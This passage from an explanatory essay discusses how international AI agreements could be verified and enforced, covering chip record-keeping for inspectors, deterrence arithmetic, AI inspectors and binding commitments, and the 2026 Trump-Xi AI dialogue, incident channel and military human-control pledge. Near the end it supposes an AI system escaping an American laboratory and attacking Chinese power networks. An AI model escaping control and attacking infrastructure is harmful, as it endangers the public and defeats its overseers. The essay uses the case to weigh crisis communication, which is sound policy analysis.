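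Inspectors who count the chips in a data centre still can't tell whether it is running a customer service program or training a forbidden model. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors could later repeat small parts of the run to see whether the record matched the snapshots. They would also track who bought the chips, so that nobody could build up a large stock outside the system.

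Inspectors would still miss some chips. Suppose a banned training run needs 100,000 chips for three months, and a government has hidden 5,000. The run would take five years on those chips. But if each year better methods halve the computing power needed, the government could wait two years and then finish in 15 months. A limit based on computing power would therefore have to get stricter over time, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

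Imperfect inspections can deter cheating. In the RAND example with a danger of 5, a promise to hold back was worth keeping if the chance of AGI arriving before the rival responded was below about 42%. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each month, and a state responds as soon as it detects cheating, inspectors need only a 7% chance per month of catching a cheater. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each month, they need about 35%. Governments would be wise to set up inspections early, because less reliable ones are enough while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon.

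Some agreements might survive even without inspections. Stafford and Trager tested a version of their model in which the leader cannot see whether the laggard is researching in secret. The laggard would sometimes cheat, so the leader would refuse to share its technology. But if transformative AI was far away, or accidents were likely or severe, the laggard did better by accepting the leader's technology and saving the cost of research. This result is less reassuring when a breakthrough seems close.

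A government may also fear that inspectors will steal its secrets. The IAEA can weigh uranium without learning how to build a better reactor, but someone who examines a training run might learn how to train a better model. Inspectors could also discover where the data centres are vulnerable to sabotage.

### Could AI enforce agreements?

AI might help rivals check whether each is keeping an agreement. The two governments could agree on an AI inspector, let it examine secret code and training records, and allow it to report only whether the inspected country had broken the rules. They could then erase everything it had seen, which they can't do with a human inspector's memory. AI could also compare satellite images, customs records and electricity use much faster than people can, which would make a hidden data centre easier to find.

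Both sides would have to trust an AI system before they could use it as an inspector. If an American company built it, Chinese officials would suspect that it was spying on them or would overlook American cheating. The two countries could build one together or each use their own, but two separate systems might produce different findings. A state could also use AI to produce false records. Whether AI makes cheating easier or harder depends on whether it is better at hiding evidence or at finding it, and nobody knows which.

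A more ambitious idea is to use AI to make promises binding. Suppose A promises B 100 a year from its AI profits. They could give control of the money to an AI system that pays B every year unless B breaks the agreement. This would partly substitute for the court that states lack, because neither government's next leader could simply stop the payments.

This works only if A cannot take back control. If the system runs on A's territory, A's police can switch it off. If it runs in a neutral country, A can stop sending the money. A system that could overcome such resistance would need considerable power over both governments, so by building it they would cause the loss of control that the agreement was meant to prevent. AI is therefore more promising for limited commitments, such as releasing a deposit that both sides have already paid to a third country.

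Satellite monitoring, export licences and nuclear inspections exist today, but there are only proposals for chips that would keep records for a rival's inspectors, AI systems that would enforce promises between great powers, and treaty inspections of AI training.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Both governments want to lead in AI, but they describe their aims differently. President Trump told reporters in September 2026, "Whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Later that month in Washington, President Xi said AI should always remain under human control and serve people's well-being. However, Xi has an obvious interest in talking about cooperation while China is short of chips.

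American companies had been calling for a slower pace before the two leaders met. Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown that month, but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also scaled back his company's development, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." OpenAI then asked governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for warning one another about threats.

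Those statements went further than anything the two governments have said, because both companies accepted moving more slowly than they could. But neither company can speak for its competitors or for Washington, and a Chinese official could not easily check how much either had slowed down. The fear of Chinese competition that Amodei described also gives both companies a reason to speed up again.

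Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the Chinese and American governments held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States, shortly before the summit. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two sides agreed to hold another exchange on the risks and benefits of AI by November and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The American text calls it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, although the White House said China had also agreed to use it.

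The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the AI dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and wanted to prevent misunderstandings. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel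 or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen pointed out that neither government had explained how the new pledge would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue in November or any exchange of testing methods.

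The competition continued that same week. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the leaders met, and Bessent said afterwards that American companies had to keep their lead. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

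| Agreed step | What each government gives up | How the other can check |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Officials' time | It attends the meetings |
| Incident channel | Secrecy about some of its failures | Only if it learns of an incident another way |
| Humans in major military decisions | Possibly some speed in combat | No method announced |

The three steps are mostly talk, since neither side has given up much. None of them limits what anyone may build, divides the gains from AI or imposes a penalty for cheating. The military pledge would be particularly hard to verify, because an outside observer cannot tell whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or approved it without thinking.

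The incident channel could still help because it deals with an easier problem. Suppose an AI system escapes from an American laboratory and starts breaking into Chinese power networks. Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. Both governments want to avoid that, so neither needs the threat of a penalty to use the channel. But Beijing might not believe a warning, because a government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident. A warning would be more believable if it came before any damage and included information that helped China stop the system, but Washington would then have to admit a serious failure to a rival.

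Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They first agreed to limit their long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, by which time each could count the other's launchers by satellite. On AI, the American and Chinese governments have reached roughly the hotline stage, but their channel lacks the staffing and procedures that would show it is ready to use. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they will have to divide their attention between AI and tariffs.
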